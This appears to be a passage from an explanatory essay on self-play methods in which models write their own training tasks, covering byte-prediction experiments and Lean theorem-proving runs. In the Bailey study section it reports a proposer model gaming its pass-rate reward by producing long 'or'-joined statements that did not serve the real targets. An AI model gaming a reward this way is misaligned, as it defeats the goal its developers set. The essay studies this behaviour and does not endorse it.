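The generator needs a reward, and predicting badly is no guide to what is worth learning. A program that prints random bytes would keep the learner's errors high for ever, as static would for Schmidhuber's curious machine. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare two directions. One is the gradient, the direction in which the new bytes would push the learner's weights. The other is the direction in which those weights have moved over the latter half of training so far. In simplified form,

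reward = size of (gradient on the new bytes · recent change in the weights)

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers weight by weight and adds up the results. Random bytes push the weights in directions that don't add up over time, so they earn little. Bytes that the learner already predicts well produce almost no gradient, so they earn little too.

This is close to the formula for a useful task, which depends on the angle between the task's gradient and the gradient of a target people care about. Here the learner's own recent progress replaces the target. This gives the generator a direction without anyone choosing one, but it rewards the generator for tasks that continue what the learner has been learning, which may not be what people want.

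Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and other data. Its prediction errors fell steadily as they spent more computing, along the curve

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing, E is the level below which the error can't fall, and α sets how fast it falls. The values of α were similar to those for models trained directly on the same kind of data, DNA excepted. But the researchers expect a higher floor, E, for a model that has seen no natural data. It can learn to expect repetition, nesting and simple arithmetic patterns, but it has no way to learn which city is the capital of France.

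Cowsik and colleagues compared a self-play generator with a fixed source that drew programs at random from the same language. This is the cleanest test of automated choice in any of this work, because only the method of choosing programs differs. The learner improved much more slowly with random programs. The self-play generator was writing programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random drawing would take an estimated 53,000 rounds or more to produce one.

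Training on hand-designed artificial grammars, which have nested structure like that of sentences, gave lower errors on text and code than self-play did. Self-play did much better on images, music, audio and speech. It was also better at inferring a rule from examples in the prompt, reaching almost 100% on both reversing a string and looking up a paired item, while the grammar-trained model did well only on the lookup task. People who know the target can supply better practice for it, but automated choice did better when nobody had specified a target.

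All these models have fewer than 25 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a typical assistant. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate partly by measuring errors on web text and DNA, which let in some information about natural data. Predicting bytes more accurately is also very different from solving problems. The experiment shows that a model can choose practice that transfers widely at a basic level, but not that a capable assistant would gain anything similar by choosing its own tasks.

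### After the easy gains

The strongest argument for letting models write training tasks is that they can keep producing new ones after a fixed pool would have run out. Few training runs have been long enough to test this. Zhao and colleagues found that their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps on tests resembling their training tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to have levelled off. The larger models in *R-Zero* began to get worse after two or three rounds.

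Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for much longer than earlier work, with 200 rounds on the Lean statements and more than 6 billion tokens. They found three separate reasons why it stalls.

A proposer that doesn't learn is in effect a larger pool of tasks. If the Conjecturer never trains, the Solver soon learns to prove the kinds of statement the Conjecturer tends to write. The number of statements left to learn from then falls with each round, until the method is little more than ordinary reinforcement learning.

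When the Conjecturer was rewarded only for the Solver's pass rate, it gamed the reward by writing statements whose conclusions joined many claims with "or". Such statements made up fewer than 10% of the original targets but more than 80% of what this Conjecturer wrote late in training, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The statements were the right difficulty and the Solver could prove many of them, so it had more to train on, but the extra training didn't help with the targets. *Absolute Zero* also rewards its proposer by pass rate alone, and its published runs may have been too short for this problem to appear.

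The third cause is a loss of variety in the Solver's proofs. Under one common training method, its proofs became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so it either always or never proved a given statement. The Conjecturer gets no reward for pass rates of 0 or 1, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the Solver only on correct proofs of statements that it proved at most half the time. Chae and colleagues saw a milder form of the same loss of variety in *Absolute Zero*, where the model's outputs became more predictable as training went on, though more slowly when the proposer wasn't trained.

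The Guide prevented the endless "or" statements, but it relied heavily on people to do so. The researchers ran a long trial, noted what was wrong with the statements it produced, and rewrote the Guide's instructions so that it would score such statements lower. They expect that harder targets would need a Guide that learns which stepping stones work. The measured benefit was also small. Curves fitted to the results level off at 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a gap not much larger than the 1.1 points by which such estimates vary.

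Ordinary reinforcement learning levels off about 7% lower than the full method, so writing stepping stones kept the model improving past the point where it would have stopped with the fixed set alone. But if the fitted curve is right, the full method also levels off, leaving about a third of the statements unproved however long it runs.
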